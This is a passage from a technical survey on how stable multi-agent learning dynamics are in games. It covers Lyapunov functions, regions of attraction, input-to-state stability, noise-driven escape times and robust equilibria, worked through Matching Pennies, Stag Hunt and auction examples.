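This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another, between half-half and the agents' current strategies. When one differentiates V along the learning equations, the payoff terms of the two agents cancel and leave

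dV/dt = −(T/2) [ (2x − 1) ln(x/(1 − x)) + (2y − 1) ln(y/(1 − y)) ].

In each product both factors have the same sign, so the bracket is positive everywhere except at half-half. When T is positive, V therefore falls, so the agents return to half-half from any start where both use both actions. At T = 0, V stays constant, which is equivalent to the conservation of the product shown earlier. Hussain and colleagues use a weighted version of the distance V to prove that Q-learners converge in a much wider class of games.

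The certificate covers only the system it was computed for. V falls along every path of the differential equation at T = 0.1, but it rises near half-half for round-by-round learners with a rate of 0.05.

### Regions of attraction

Asymptotic stability is a local property. It guarantees that agents return to an equilibrium from some area around it, but doesn't specify how large that area is. The region of attraction is the full set of starting points from which the agents reach a given equilibrium.

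In a Stag Hunt, two agents each choose to hunt stag or hare. Let both earn 4 if they both choose stag, 3 if they both choose hare, and 0 otherwise. Both joint choices are strict equilibria. If both agents choose stag with the same probability s, stag pays 4s on average and hare pays 3(1 − s), and the replicator dynamics become

ds/dt = s(1 − s)(7s − 3).

If s, the share of the time that agents hunt stag, is above 3/7 (about 43 per cent), they converge to stag. Below 3/7, they converge to hare. Convergence to stag can be proved with the function V = 1 − s, which falls whenever s is between 3/7 and 1. Agents that all hunt stag can therefore recover from a disturbance that lowers s to 45 per cent, but not from one that lowers it to 40 per cent. In the second case, they converge just as reliably to hare, the equilibrium with the lower payoff.

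When agents start with different strategies, the boundary is a curve. An agent that starts by choosing stag 60 per cent of the time can raise its partner's rate from 30 per cent, but not from 20.

The better equilibrium doesn't always have the larger region. If a lone hare hunter also earned 3, the threshold would rise from 3/7 to 3/4, although the payoffs at both equilibria would stay the same. A region can also be tiny, as it is for mutual B in the earlier game with A and B. So if a paper calls an equilibrium "stable" without giving the size of its region, readers learn little about the disturbances it can withstand.

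An equilibrium is globally asymptotically stable if its region of attraction includes every starting point. For the replicator and Q-learning equations, "every starting point" can only mean those where all actions have positive probability, because agents following these equations never start using an action that has zero probability.

### Disturbances that do not stop

All these definitions concern a push that ends. Input-to-state stability covers disturbances that last. Sontag, in *Stability and Stabilization*, writes global asymptotic stability as a single inequality, ‖p(t) − p\*‖ ≤ β(‖p(0) − p\*‖, t), in which β grows with the initial distance and decays to zero over time. Input-to-state stability adds a term for a disturbance w:

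‖p(t) − p\*‖ ≤ β(‖p(0) − p\*‖, t) + γ(sup ‖w‖)

Here sup ‖w‖ is the largest size the disturbance reaches, and γ is an increasing function that starts at zero. The effect of the starting point wears off, and the remaining deviation depends on the disturbance. *Remarks on input to state stability of perturbed gradient flows* (2021) points out that if the disturbance fades away, the deviation does too. *Robust Reinforcement Learning for Risk-Sensitive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (2022) uses the same inequality, measured from an equilibrium, for systems that move in discrete steps.

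A single Q-learner with two actions has this property. Let z = ln(x/(1 − x)) and let d(t) be the payoff difference between its actions, which it cannot control. Then dz/dt = d(t) − Tz, and if d never exceeds D in size,

|z(t)| ≤ e^(−Tt) |z(0)| + D/T.

The 80 per cent mark in Matching Pennies comes from this guarantee with D = 2 and an even start, where the opponent was the disturbance.

Strategies are probabilities, so they stay bounded under any disturbance. Input-to-state stability adds useful information because γ is small when the disturbance is small. Many systems have this property only locally. *Input-to-State Stability of Newton Methods for Generalized Equations in Nonlinear Optimization* (2024) defines this local version, which requires the disturbance to stay below a fixed size.

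The Stag Hunt shows what happens when a disturbance exceeds that size. Suppose a lasting fault moves the agents from stag towards hare at a constant speed w, so that the share of stag, s, follows ds/dt = s(1 − s)(7s − 3) − w. If all agents start at stag, a fault of w = 0.4 lowers the share to about 83 per cent and holds it there. Learning can offset a fault of at most about 0.42, so a fault of 0.45 pushes the share below 3/7. The agents then move to hare and stay there even after the fault is repaired.

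### Random payoffs

Learners that sample their payoffs face disturbances in every round, some of which can be very large. An agent that sees only the payoff of the action it played can estimate the payoffs of all its actions by dividing the payoff it received by the probability of playing that action and setting the other estimates to zero. These estimates are right on average, but if an agent plays an action 1 per cent of the time and receives a payoff of 1, its estimate for that round is 100. One such round can push the agents out of any small neighbourhood of the equilibrium, possibly permanently, so no local guarantee can hold with certainty.

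*Survival of the strictest* (Giannou, Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis and Mertikopoulos, 2021) defines stability as a high-probability guarantee. For every neighbourhood U of the equilibrium and every δ > 0, there must be a smaller neighbourhood such that agents who start inside it stay in U in every round with probability at least 1 − δ. They must also converge to the equilibrium with probability at least 1 − δ. For FTRL learners with noisy payoffs, strict equilibria have this property and mixed ones do not.

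The proof for strict equilibria adapts the Lyapunov argument to allow for noise that sometimes raises the Lyapunov function. Giannou and colleagues separately bound the total contributions of random noise, systematic error and the finite step size. With probability at least 1 − δ, each total always stays below a quarter of the permitted level, and the agents start where the function is below the remaining quarter. The learning rates have to shrink over time for these totals to stay finite, so the result does not cover agents that keep learning at a constant rate.

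Global stability requires convergence from every starting point with probability 1. *Multi-agent Bayesian Learning with Adaptive Strategies* (Wu, Amin and Ozdaglar, 2020) gives an example in which it fails. Two firms repeatedly choose how much to produce, while a shared information system estimates demand from prices. The true price is 2 minus total output, plus noise, but the system also considers a false hypothesis in which the price is 4 minus three times total output, plus noise. If the firms knew the true hypothesis, each would produce 2/3. If the system gives both hypotheses equal weight, each firm produces 1/2. Total output is then 1, and both hypotheses predict an average price of 1, so further data cannot correct the error. Runs from the same starting point can end at either outcome, depending on the noise. The mistaken outcome has the higher price and gives each firm a profit of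 0.50 instead of 0.44.

Some random disturbances, such as Gaussian noise, have no maximum size, so the γ term in the input-to-state stability inequality has no finite value. *Input-to-State Stability in Probability* (2023) replaces the bound that always holds with one that holds with a stated probability.

### Agents that stop following their algorithm

*Robust Learning Equilibrium* (Ashlagi, Monderer and Tennenholtz, 2006) drops the assumption, made so far, that every agent follows its learning rule. A learning equilibrium is a set of learning algorithms such that no agent can raise its long-run average payoff by abandoning its own algorithm, whichever game from a given class the agents are playing. The equilibrium is robust if this remains true after all agents have behaved arbitrarily for any finite number of rounds. A further version also allows the system that reports results to the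 agents to fail for a finite time.

One example is a repeated auction in which the highest bidder wins and pays its bid. Each agent knows only its own valuation and, after each round, the winning bid and how many agents made it. The algorithm bids one more than the highest rival bid that the agent remembers, up to one less than its own valuation, and tries lower bids when it remembers no competition. Its robustness depends on how much the agents remember. If they remember only the last round, a rival with the lower valuation can exploit them by repeating the bids 1, 1, 3, and wins every third auction cheaply. If they remember everything, one mistake has a permanent effect. Suppose the agents value the item at 7 and 3, and the second agent once bids 5 by mistake. The first agent then bids 6 in every later round and earns 1, although a bid of 3 would win and earn 4.

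The algorithm is robust if its memory grows without limit but every round eventually drops out of it, as when the algorithm remembers only the most recent half of all rounds. Once a failure has dropped out of memory, bidding returns to the auction's ordinary equilibrium, except in increasingly rare rounds when the winner tests a lower bid.

This is the only kind of stability here that also covers an agent with a motive to misbehave, but recovery can be slow. If agents remember the most recent half of history, a mistaken bid in round 10,000 makes the winner overpay until about round 20,000. The definition still counts this as full recovery, because a finite loss doesn't change a long-run average. Ashlagi and colleagues believe their auction results also apply to impatient agents, but that is hard to accept when agents remember this much.

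### Unique and globally stable

A globally asymptotically stable equilibrium gives the strongest guarantee about temporary disturbances, because agents converge to it from every starting point. It is the only resting point, since agents that started at another would stay there. A fault may distort payoffs, jam an agent or scramble everyone's strategies while it lasts, but once it ends, the agents return to the equilibrium from wherever the fault left them. Applying this guarantee doesn't require knowing how large the fault was or where the boundary of a region of attraction lies.

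In the Stag Hunt, Q-learners that explore enough have only one resting point, and they reach it from every start. With T = 2, each hunts stag about 76 per cent of the time at that point. This exploration lowers their earnings to about 2.5 each on average, from the 4 they would earn if both always hunted stag.

Learners can spiral away from the only equilibrium of Matching Pennies, so uniqueness alone doesn't guarantee convergence. Even with global stability, a lasting change in the payoffs can move the equilibrium, and the agents will then converge just as reliably to the new one.

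| Notion | Perturbation covered | Promise | Not promised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium exists | None | At the equilibrium, no agent gains by changing its strategy alone | That agents reach it, stay near it or return to it |
| Lyapunov stability | One small displacement | Agents stay close | Return; protection against repeated pushes that add up |
| Asymptotic stability | One displacement within the region of attraction | Agents stay close after small displacements and return | A large region; a fast return |
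| Exponential stability | One displacement, near the equilibrium | Return at a known minimum rate | Anything about large displacements |
| Global asymptotic stability | Any displacement, and any temporary fault once it has ended | Return to the same equilibrium from every start | A fast return; an unchanged equilibrium if the payoffs change for good |
| Input-to-state stability | Lasting disturbances of limited size (small ones only, if the property is local) | A deviation that shrinks with the disturbance | Return to the exact equilibrium while the disturbance lasts |
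| Stability with high probability | Random errors in observed payoffs, after a start near the equilibrium | Agents stay close and converge, with a probability as near to 1 as desired if they start close enough | Certainty; recovery after an unlucky run |
| Robust learning equilibrium | Arbitrary behaviour by any agents for a finite time; in one version, false reports too | Afterwards, no agent gains in the long run by abandoning its algorithm | Quick recovery; tolerance of permanent faults |

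## How does stability limit undesired behaviour?

Input-to-state stability guarantees that a small lasting disturbance causes only a small deviation from equilibrium. A designer or regulator also needs to know how small. If they know how fast the agents return to equilibrium, a short calculation converts the size of the disturbance into a limit on the deviation, and then into a limit on how often the agents do something undesired.

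### From a rate of return to a bound

Write Δ(t) for the distance between the joint strategy and the equilibrium at time t. Without any disturbance, let this distance shrink at rate r, so that dΔ/dt ≤ −rΔ. Now let a lasting disturbance move the joint strategy at a speed of at most D, in a direction that may keep changing. At worst it pushes straight away from the equilibrium, which gives

dΔ/dt ≤ −rΔ + D.

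To solve this, multiply by exp(rt) and collect the terms in Δ on the left:

d/dt [exp(rt) Δ(t)] ≤ D exp(rt).

Integrating from 0 to t and dividing by exp(rt) yields

Δ(t) ≤ exp(−rt) Δ(0) + (D/r)(1 − exp(−rt)) ≤ exp(−rt) Δ(0) + D/r.

The initial deviation fades, leaving a deviation of at most D/r, the distance at which the agents return as fast as the disturbance pushes them away. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* (2021) derives this bound from a standard comparison lemma and applies it to a wide range of nonlinear systems. If all undisturbed paths approach each other, Δ can also be the distance between a disturbed path and an undisturbed one, so the agents need not have reached equilibrium when the disturbance begins.

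Suppose agents learn in rounds and each round multiplies the deviation by a factor c below 1. A disturbance that adds up to D per round then leaves a deviation of at most D + cD + c²D + … = D/(1 − c). *Online Learning in Stabilized Linear Dynamical Games with Adversarial Disturbances* (2025) uses a similar sum for several learners that steer one shared system, to limit how far the system's state can move when one learner switches to any other policy in its permitted set. The same mathematics therefore covers a co-player that changes its policy.

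The rate r usually holds only within some distance R of the equilibrium, so the agents must start within that distance, and D/r must be no larger than R. At the edge of this region, the agents then return at a speed of at least rR, which is no less than D, so the disturbance can't push them out. *Geometry Induced Contraction Degradation and Stabilization of Learning Enabled Observers* (2026) proves this for learned observers, programs that estimate a system's state from sensor readings. If D/r is larger than R, the calculation gives no bound, and the agents may end up at another equilibrium, as they did under the larger fault in the Stag Hunt.

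D and r are not always independent either. In the observers, the strength of the correction affects the rate of return and also multiplies the sensor noise, so a change that raises r can also raise D.

### From deviations to undesired actions

Let B(p) be the probability that the agents take an action, or a combination of actions, that someone has marked as undesired. If B changes by at most L per unit of deviation, then

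B(p(t)) ≤ B(p\*) + L exp(−rt) Δ(0) + LD/r.

In the long run, the probability of undesired behaviour exceeds its equilibrium value by at most LD/r. For a single action of one agent in Matching Pennies, L is 1, because the probability of that action can't change by more than the joint strategy moves. For the event that both agents play heads, which has probability xy, L is at most 0.81 within 0.1 of the half-half equilibrium. A deviation of 0.1 can therefore raise the probability of this event from 25 per cent to at most 33 per cent.

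One can also solve the formula for the largest acceptable disturbance. If a regulator tolerates an excess of 5 percentage points for a single action, and the agents return at a rate of r = 0.1, the disturbance can be as large as 0.005. An engineer can compare that limit with the known errors of the sensors or the payoff estimates.

The bound limits only how far undesired behaviour can rise above its equilibrium level. If the agents choose the undesired action 30 per cent of the time at equilibrium, stability keeps the rate close to 30 per cent.

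### A lasting push in Matching Pennies

In the linear equations for the agents' deviations u and v from half-half, the payoff terms move the agents around the equilibrium without changing their distance from it. Only exploration brings them back, so the rate r equals T, which is 0.1 here. Suppose errors in the payoffs push the joint strategy at a speed of up to D = 0.01. The bound D/r is then 0.1. Near half-half, an extra payoff of η for heads raises an agent's probability of heads at a speed of η/4, so an error of about 0.028 for each agent is enough to push the joint strategy at speed D.

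At that distance, one agent may play heads 60 per cent of the time. An opponent that knows this can play tails every round, winning 60 per cent of rounds and losing 40 per cent. Its average gain is then 0.2 a round, compared with zero at the equilibrium.

A constant push of 0.01 shifts the resting point by about 0.01. A push of the same size can move the agents by 0.1 only if it turns with them, once every 6.3 units of time, as when someone pushes a swing at the right moment. A test that uses only constant errors would therefore underestimate the worst case by a factor of ten.

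Without exploration (T = 0), a constant push is still harmless in the linear equations, because the agents move in a loop that stays within 0.02 of half-half. But a push in step with the cycle adds 0.01 to their distance from half-half in every unit of time, and nothing brings them back. The distance reaches 0.2 after 20 units and, in the linear equations, grows without limit. In the game itself, such a push drives the agents towards nearly deterministic strategies.

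In the full learning equations, unlike the linear ones, the pull of exploration weakens slightly away from half-half, and the payoff terms don't preserve the distance exactly. Within a distance R of half-half, the rate of return can drop to about 0.1 − 1.2R². For D = 0.01, the condition D ≤ rR first holds at R = 0.12, so the bound on the distance loosens from 0.1 to 0.12. For D above 0.011, the condition doesn't hold at any R, and the argument gives no bound.

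Measuring distance with V, the Lyapunov function used earlier for Matching Pennies, removes this problem. Payoff errors η₁ and η₂ add uη₁ + vη₂ to dV/dt, while exploration subtracts at least 4T(u² + v²). V therefore falls whenever the distance from half-half exceeds √(η₁² + η₂²)/(4T), which is 0.1 for the errors above. If both agents start out using both actions, they end up within about 0.101 of half-half. The plain distance failed because it can briefly grow even while the agents are returning to half-half.

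The bound becomes looser again when agents learn in rounds. At a learning rate of 0.01, one unit of time lasts ten rounds, so the same disturbance adds 0.001 per round. Each round multiplies the deviation by about 0.995, so the bound is 0.001/(1 − 0.995) = 0.2, twice the figure from the differential equation. At a learning rate of 0.05, deviations grow even without a disturbance, so no bound of this kind exists.

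### Random noise

Random noise doesn't time itself to the agents' cycle, so D/r is too pessimistic for it. The usual model is white noise, which adds an independent random shift with variance σ²dt to each agent's strategy in every short interval dt. In the linear equations, the mean squared distance S from half-half then follows

dS/dt = −2TS + 2σ².

The total variance across the two agents settles at σ²/T. With σ = 0.02 and T = 0.1, this is 0.004, or 0.002 per agent, which gives each agent a standard deviation of about 4.5 percentage points. Halving T would double the worst-case bound D/T but raise this standard deviation by only 41 per cent.

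In this model, the deviations follow a normal distribution, and the share of time that the agents spend further than R from half-half is exp(−TR²/σ²). For R = 0.15, that is 0.36 per cent. *Contraction Theory for Nonlinear Stability Analysis and Learning-based Control* gives a bound for nonlinear systems that uses only the mean squared distance. Here the bound is 0.004/0.15², or 18 per cent. It is about fifty times looser, but it does not require a normal distribution.

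Some of the noise comes from the learning process itself, because agents have to estimate each other's behaviour from a limited number of rounds. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) studies this in Matching Pennies with a different learning rule, the lagging anchor, which pulls each agent towards an average of its own past strategies. Its calculated fluctuation sizes agree well with simulations. The noise also keeps the agents moving in irregular cycles. Q-learners with T = 0.1 also move in irregular cycles, because each cycle removes only about half of a deviation and new shocks arrive before the old ones have faded.

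At T = 0 nothing offsets the noise, so the variance per agent grows by 0.0004 per unit of time, and the standard deviation reaches 20 percentage points after 100 units. The linear equations soon become inaccurate, but the full equations lead to the same conclusion. Cauvin, Legacci and Mertikopoulos (2025), in *The impact of uncertainty on regularized learning in games*, analyse FTRL learners without exploration under continual noise. In zero-sum games whose equilibrium uses every action, the agents leave any region bounded away from the edge of the strategy space in finite expected time, but their expected time to return is infinite.

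*Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in Zero-Sum Games* (2021) finds that two agents that learn in rounds by exponential weights with fixed learning rates play nearly pure strategies almost all the time. In Matching Pennies, an opponent who can tell which side such an agent currently favours gains close to 1 per round, whereas exploration limited the gain to 0.2.

### Why escape is rare but certain

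Even a deviation that occurs only 0.36 per cent of the time will occur eventually. White noise has no maximum size, so some run of shocks in the same direction will carry the agents across any boundary. *The large deviation approach to statistical mechanics* (2008) points out that an attracting point is no longer strictly attracting once there is any noise.

Mark Freidlin and Alexander Wentzell worked out how long the agents stay inside the boundary. For weak noise, the expected time before they leave grows like exp(C/σ²), where C is the least effort needed to drive the system to the boundary against its tendency to return. For Matching Pennies and a boundary at distance R, C is TR². *Sample Path Large Deviations for Stochastic Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (2015) explains this intuitively by dividing time into stretches and treating each as an attempt to escape. Each attempt succeeds with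 a probability of roughly exp(−C/σ²), so escape takes about exp(C/σ²) attempts. The noise in that model comes from the finite number N of agents in a population, and the expected time to escape grows exponentially in N.

The linear equations of Matching Pennies let us calculate the expected wait exactly. The table gives this wait, in the time units of the learning equations, for agents who start at half-half and a boundary at distance 0.15.

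| Noise strength σ | Expected wait, T = 0.1 | Expected wait, T = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.04 | 11 | 7 |
| 0.02 | 310 | 28 |
| 0.01 | 1.4 billion | 113 |

Halving the noise from 0.02 to 0.01 multiplies the escape time by more than four million with exploration, but only by four without it. *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning* (2009) finds a similarly slow increase in Rock-Paper-Scissors. When deviations neither grow nor fade by themselves, the escape time rises only in proportion to the batch size (the number of rounds agents play between updates).

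These long waits depend heavily on the noise estimate. If σ is really 0.011 instead of 0.01, the wait falls from 1.4 billion to about 34 million. The formula also assumes many small shocks, so it does not cover learners whose payoff estimates are occasionally very far off.

An escape does little lasting harm in Matching Pennies, because the agents come back. Escapes matter more in games with several stable equilibria. *Dynamical selection of Nash equilibria using Experience Weighted Attraction Learning* (2017) uses Freidlin and Wentzell's theory to calculate how often noise carries learners from one stable state to another. Agents in the Stag Hunt could therefore hunt stag for a very long time and then switch to hare, even though neither the payoffs nor the learning rule has changed. The theory also predicts the most likely route. As noise falls, escapes concentrate where the least push from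 noise is enough to leave, a result that *Freidlin-Wentzell collision-laws between self-stabilizing diffusions* (2026) restates.

A guarantee against random noise must therefore specify a time span. With σ = 0.01 and T = 0.1, the chance of crossing the boundary within a million units of time is about 0.07 per cent.

### Deviations that grow before they shrink

The derivation of D/r assumed that deviations start to shrink at once. Negative eigenvalues do not guarantee this. Consider two deviations A and B with

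dA/dt = −A + 20B

dB/dt = −B

This system's matrix has rows (−1, 20) and (0, −1), and both eigenvalues are −1. If the system starts at A = 0 and B = 1, the solution is B = exp(−t) and A = 20t exp(−t). B decays steadily but adds to A as it does, so the distance from zero rises to about 7.4 near t = 1 and doesn't fall back below 1 until t = 4.5.

*Nonreciprocal many-body physics* (2026) describes a test for this behaviour based on a system's reactivity, the fastest rate at which any small deviation can initially grow. Reactivity is the largest eigenvalue of the average of the matrix and its transpose. If it is positive, some deviations grow before they fade. In the example it is 9. In the linear equations of Matching Pennies it is −T, because the two agents influence each other with equal strength and opposite sign.

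Temporary growth can have permanent effects if it carries the system out of the region of attraction. In the example, if that region reached only to a distance of 5, a displacement of 1 could grow enough to leave it. *Transient Instability and Patterns of Reactivity in Diffusive-Chemotaxis Soil Carbon Dynamics* (2025) describes such a case in a model of soil carbon. Small disturbances of a stable uniform state can grow until the linear equations no longer apply, and the system then settles into a different pattern.

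Reading r = 1 off the eigenvalues also underestimates the effect of lasting disturbances. A constant push of size D on B leads to B = D and A = 20D, whereas r = 1 would imply a deviation of at most D. A correct bound needs a distance that shrinks from the start. Dividing A by 20 before measuring gives a distance that shrinks at a rate of at least 0.5. Converting back to the ordinary distance multiplies the bound by 20, so the deviation is at most 20D/0.5 = 40D. *Generalization in Supervised Learning Through Riemannian Contraction* (2022) states the general form, χD/r, where χ measures how unevenly the new distance stretches different directions.

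One-way influence is common among agents, and it can make the effect of a disturbance grow along a chain. In one example, ten Q-learners form a line, all with T = 1. The first earns the same from heads and tails, and each of the others wins 2 if it matches the agent before it and loses 2 if it doesn't. At the only QRE, every agent plays heads half the time, and all ten eigenvalues are −1. If an error makes heads look better to the first agent by 0.004, that agent settles at playing heads 50.1 per cent of the time. While the deviations are small, each follower roughly doubles the deviation of the agent before it, and the tenth agent ends up playing heads 86 per cent of the time. An estimate based on the eigenvalues alone would have put the deviation at 0.1 percentage points.

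Eigenvalues can be even more misleading when the system changes over time. *A Radial and Tangential Framework for Studying Transient Reactivity in Two-Dimensional Systems* (2025) examines linear systems that are unstable even though freezing their equations at any moment would give a stable system. Agents whose payoffs or exploration rates vary over time could have this problem, so checking their stability at separate moments isn't enough.

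### Games that are almost zero-sum

The limits so far came from rates of return near one equilibrium of a small game, but for one large class of games, a limit of the same form holds from every starting point. In a network zero-sum game, each agent plays a separate two-agent game with each neighbour, and the payoffs of all agents add up to zero. Q-learners with positive exploration rates always converge to the single QRE of such a game. Real payoffs rarely add up to exactly zero, and even slight departures can lead to cycles or chaos. Hussain, Belardinelli and Piliouras (2023), in *Beyond Strict Competition*, prove that the agents still end up in a neighbourhood of the zero-sum game's QRE.

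They measure how far apart two games are by looking at incentives. For every agent and every switch from one strategy to another, one compares the gain from the switch in the two games while the other agents' strategies stay fixed. The largest difference is the distance between the games. If it is below δ, and p is the QRE of the zero-sum game, then in the long run

KL(p‖x(t)) ≤ Nδ/T_min.

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence summed over all N agents, and T_min is the lowest exploration rate among them.

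The proof follows the change in this divergence over time. Replacing the actual payoffs by those of the zero-sum game costs at most δ per agent. The zero-sum payoff terms then cancel when one adds up all agents, as they did in Matching Pennies, and only the effect of exploration remains:

d/dt KL(p‖x) ≤ Nδ − T_min [KL(p‖x) + KL(x‖p)].

This has the same form as the inequality for D/r, with Nδ replacing the disturbance and the exploration rate replacing the rate of return. The agents reach a trapping region, a set they cannot leave. They may cycle or behave chaotically inside it, and the payoff errors may keep changing, provided they stay within δ.

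To apply the theorem to a given network game, Hussain and colleagues find a nearby zero-sum game. They do this by minimising the sum of squared changes to the payoffs, a problem that standard software solves efficiently. The result may not be the nearest zero-sum game in terms of incentives, so it may give a larger δ than necessary. The method also requires knowing every agent's payoffs.

In one set of experiments, three agents in a chain learned with T = 0.75 in games whose maximum distance δ from a zero-sum game ranged from 0.75 to 2. All runs settled at equilibria close to the original equilibrium. When the payoffs received new errors every 50 steps, the agents' strategies kept changing but stayed near that equilibrium. In 100 variants of a ten-agent game, the strategies after a million steps lay in a limited range around the original quantal response equilibrium (QRE).

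The agents stayed much closer to equilibrium than the theorem requires. With N = 3, δ = 0.75 and T = 0.75, the bound on the divergence is 3. An agent that plays two actions equally often at equilibrium could then play one of them 99.9 per cent of the time and still be within the bound. In another example, a conflict in which agents attach different values to winning, the distance to the zero-sum game could be as large as 7.2. At that distance, the region allowed by the bound covers the entire strategy space when exploration rates are low.

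The bound is loose partly because the proof counts the full error δ however close the agents are to equilibrium, even though a payoff error affects the divergence less when the deviation is smaller. Near the equilibrium, the divergence grows with the square of the deviation, so a payoff error a hundred times smaller reduces the bound on the deviation only tenfold. For Matching Pennies with T = 0.1 and payoff errors of 0.028, the theorem guarantees only that an agent plays heads at most 91 per cent of the time. The calculation with V, which kept the size of the deviation in the error term, lowered this limit to about 60 per cent.

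The theorem can still be used to bound the probability of undesired behaviour. By Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, the probability of any event differs by at most √(KL/2) between two joint strategies. The probability of any undesired combination of actions is therefore at most √(Nδ/(2T_min)) higher than at the zero-sum game's QRE. For the three-agent chain at T = 0.75, the bound guarantees an increase of at most 10 percentage points only if δ is at most 0.005. The games in the experiments had δ between 0.75 and 2.

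## Which equilibria survive noise and errors in the payoffs?

The bounds for nearly zero-sum games limit how far payoff errors can move the agents' resting point. Some equilibria do not move at all if the errors are small enough.

### The margin of a strict equilibrium

In a strict equilibrium, any agent that switches alone to another action gets a lower payoff. Let m be the smallest such loss. If every payoff is wrong by at most ε, the errors can lower an agent's equilibrium payoff by up to ε and raise the payoff of its best alternative by up to ε. Switching alone still lowers an agent's payoff by at least m − 2ε, so the equilibrium remains strict if ε is below m/2. This holds even if the errors change from round to round, as long as they stay below m/2.

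Mutual defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma has a margin m of 2, so it survives any payoff errors below 1. Mutual stag in the Stag Hunt has a margin of 4 and survives errors below 2. Mutual B in the game with A and B has a margin of 0, so an error of 0.01 could remove it.

Errors much too small to destroy an equilibrium can still shrink its region of attraction. In the Stag Hunt, errors of up to 1 in each payoff can reduce the advantage of stag from 7s − 3 to 7s − 5, where s is the share of the time agents hunt stag. To reach mutual stag, agents then need to start with s above 71 per cent instead of 43 per cent.

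A mixed equilibrium has no margin, because an agent that randomises must earn the same from every action it uses. Small errors usually move the equilibrium. If the payoff for mutual stag is 4.1 instead of 4, the mixed equilibrium of the Stag Hunt shifts from 42.9 to 42.3 per cent stag. Small errors can also eliminate a mixed equilibrium. If an agent earns the same from two actions whatever the others do, it may mix them in any proportion, but even a tiny error in favour of one action rules out every mix.

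### Refinements and learning

Since the 1970s, game theorists have proposed many tests, called refinements, to exclude fragile or implausible equilibria. Reinhard Selten's 1975 test considers what happens when agents make small mistakes, or trembles. An equilibrium is trembling-hand perfect if there are arbitrarily small trembles that give every action some probability and leave each agent's strategy a best reply. Mutual B fails because any chance that the other agent plays A makes A the better choice. The half-half equilibrium of Matching Pennies passes because it already gives every action some probability.

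In 1986, Elon Kohlberg and Jean-François Mertens proposed strategic stability, which requires the game to have an equilibrium near the original ones under every small tremble, not just some. Single equilibria often fail this test, so they applied it to sets of equilibria.

These tests consider only the game, and learning can lead to different conclusions. Lotidis, Mertikopoulos and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Equilibria in Continuous Games*, give the example of Chicken, in which two drivers head towards each other and each wants to go straight if the other swerves. Its mixed equilibrium passes many refinements, but almost all learning rules exclude it.

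Klaus Ritzberger and Jörgen Weibull found a closer link in 1995 by looking at sets of actions. A set containing some of each agent's actions is closed under better replies if, whenever all agents keep to it, every action outside it gives an agent a strictly lower payoff than every action inside it. Under the replicator dynamics, the strategies that use only actions in the set form an asymptotically stable set exactly when this condition holds. Every such set of strategies contains a strategically stable set in Kohlberg and Mertens's sense. Cauvin and colleagues correctly state the result as an equivalence with closure under better replies, whereas Lotidis and colleagues describe it as an equivalence with strategic stability itself.

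Suppose each agent in Matching Pennies can also sit out a round for a fixed payoff. If that payoff is −2, sitting out is worse than losing, so heads and tails form a closed set. If it is −0.5, the set is not closed, because an agent that keeps losing would do better by sitting out. Switching sides would be better still, but if the agent plays its other side far more rarely than it sits out, its probability of sitting out grows first. If leaving a closed set lowers an agent's payoff by at least m, the set survives payoff errors below m/2. A set with one action per agent is closed exactly when that joint action is a strict equilibrium.

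### Why slopes matter when actions are continuous

In many games, agents choose from a continuous range of actions, such as prices or speeds. Payoffs in these games can have several peaks, so "equilibrium" here means a local equilibrium, at which no agent gains from a small change in its own action. Lotidis and colleagues call an equilibrium strategically robust if the same point remains an equilibrium in every game close enough to the original. An older concept, the essential equilibrium, only requires nearby games to have some equilibrium near the original one.

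If we measure the distance between two games in the obvious way, by the largest difference between their payoffs, no equilibrium is robust. Suppose a single agent chooses x between 0 and 1 and earns −x, so x = 0 is best. Now subtract ε exp(−2x/ε) from its payoff. The payoff changes by at most ε, but its slope at zero changes from −1 to +1, and the best choice moves to about 0.35ε. Lotidis and colleagues use this construction to remove any equilibrium with a non-zero slope in some feasible direction, and a slight tilt of the payoffs removes the others.

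They therefore measure distance by the largest difference between the games' payoff gradients, which list how fast each agent's payoff changes with its own action. The extra term above changes the slope at zero by 2 however small ε is, so the altered game no longer counts as close. In finite games, a small change in the payoffs can change the slope only a little, because an agent's expected payoff is linear in its own probabilities.

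The gradient measure leaves out errors that are small but vary sharply with the action. In the example, such an error moves the best choice by only 0.35ε, which may not matter in practice. Under the definition, the original equilibrium still counts as lost, because exactly the same point must remain an equilibrium.

With the gradient measure, an equilibrium x\* is robust exactly when there is some m > 0 such that

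⟨v(x\*), z⟩ ≤ −m‖z‖

for every direction z in which the agents can move from x\*. The vector v(x\*) contains all the agents' gradients, and the left side adds up what they would gain, per unit of movement, from small changes in their own actions. Every feasible step must therefore cost at least m per unit of length. The equilibrium then survives any gradient error smaller than m.

Payoffs can fall at a constant rate in every direction away from an equilibrium only if the equilibrium is at a corner of the set of joint actions. In the interior, the gradient at an equilibrium is zero, so payoffs don't fall at a constant rate in any direction. Along a flat edge, an agent can move in two opposite directions, and its payoff can't fall at a constant rate in both.

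Two firms with limited capacity illustrate the difference. They produce quantities x and y at no cost and sell at a price of 4 − x − y, so the first firm's profit changes with its output at the rate 4 − 2x − y. If neither firm can produce more than 1, both produce 1, where each firm's profit would still rise at a rate of 1 if it could produce more. They continue to produce 1 as long as their estimates of this rate are wrong by less than 1. If each can produce up to 2, both produce 4/3, where the rate is zero. If both then overestimate the price by 0.1, each raises its output to about 1.37.

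Lotidis and colleagues list several classes in which almost every game has a robust equilibrium. These classes include some routing games and Markov potential games, in which the environment changes with the agents' actions and a single function tracks all their incentives.

### Robust equilibria attract noisy learners

The same equilibria also attract FTRL learners that receive noisy gradients. In each round, an agent adds its noisy gradient, multiplied by a step size γ, to its running scores. The noise averages zero, and very large shocks are rare. For every δ > 0, if γ is small enough and the agents start close enough to a robust equilibrium, they converge to it with probability at least 1 − δ, whichever penalty they use.

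Giannou and colleagues' corresponding result for strict equilibria required learning rates that shrink over time. Here the learning rate γ is constant, so the shocks never become smaller. The agents can still converge because their scores accumulate. Near a robust equilibrium, the scores drift against every direction away from it at some minimum average speed. Over t rounds, this drift grows in proportion to t, while the sum of the shocks grows only in proportion to √t. The drift eventually dominates, and the agents' actions approach the corner.

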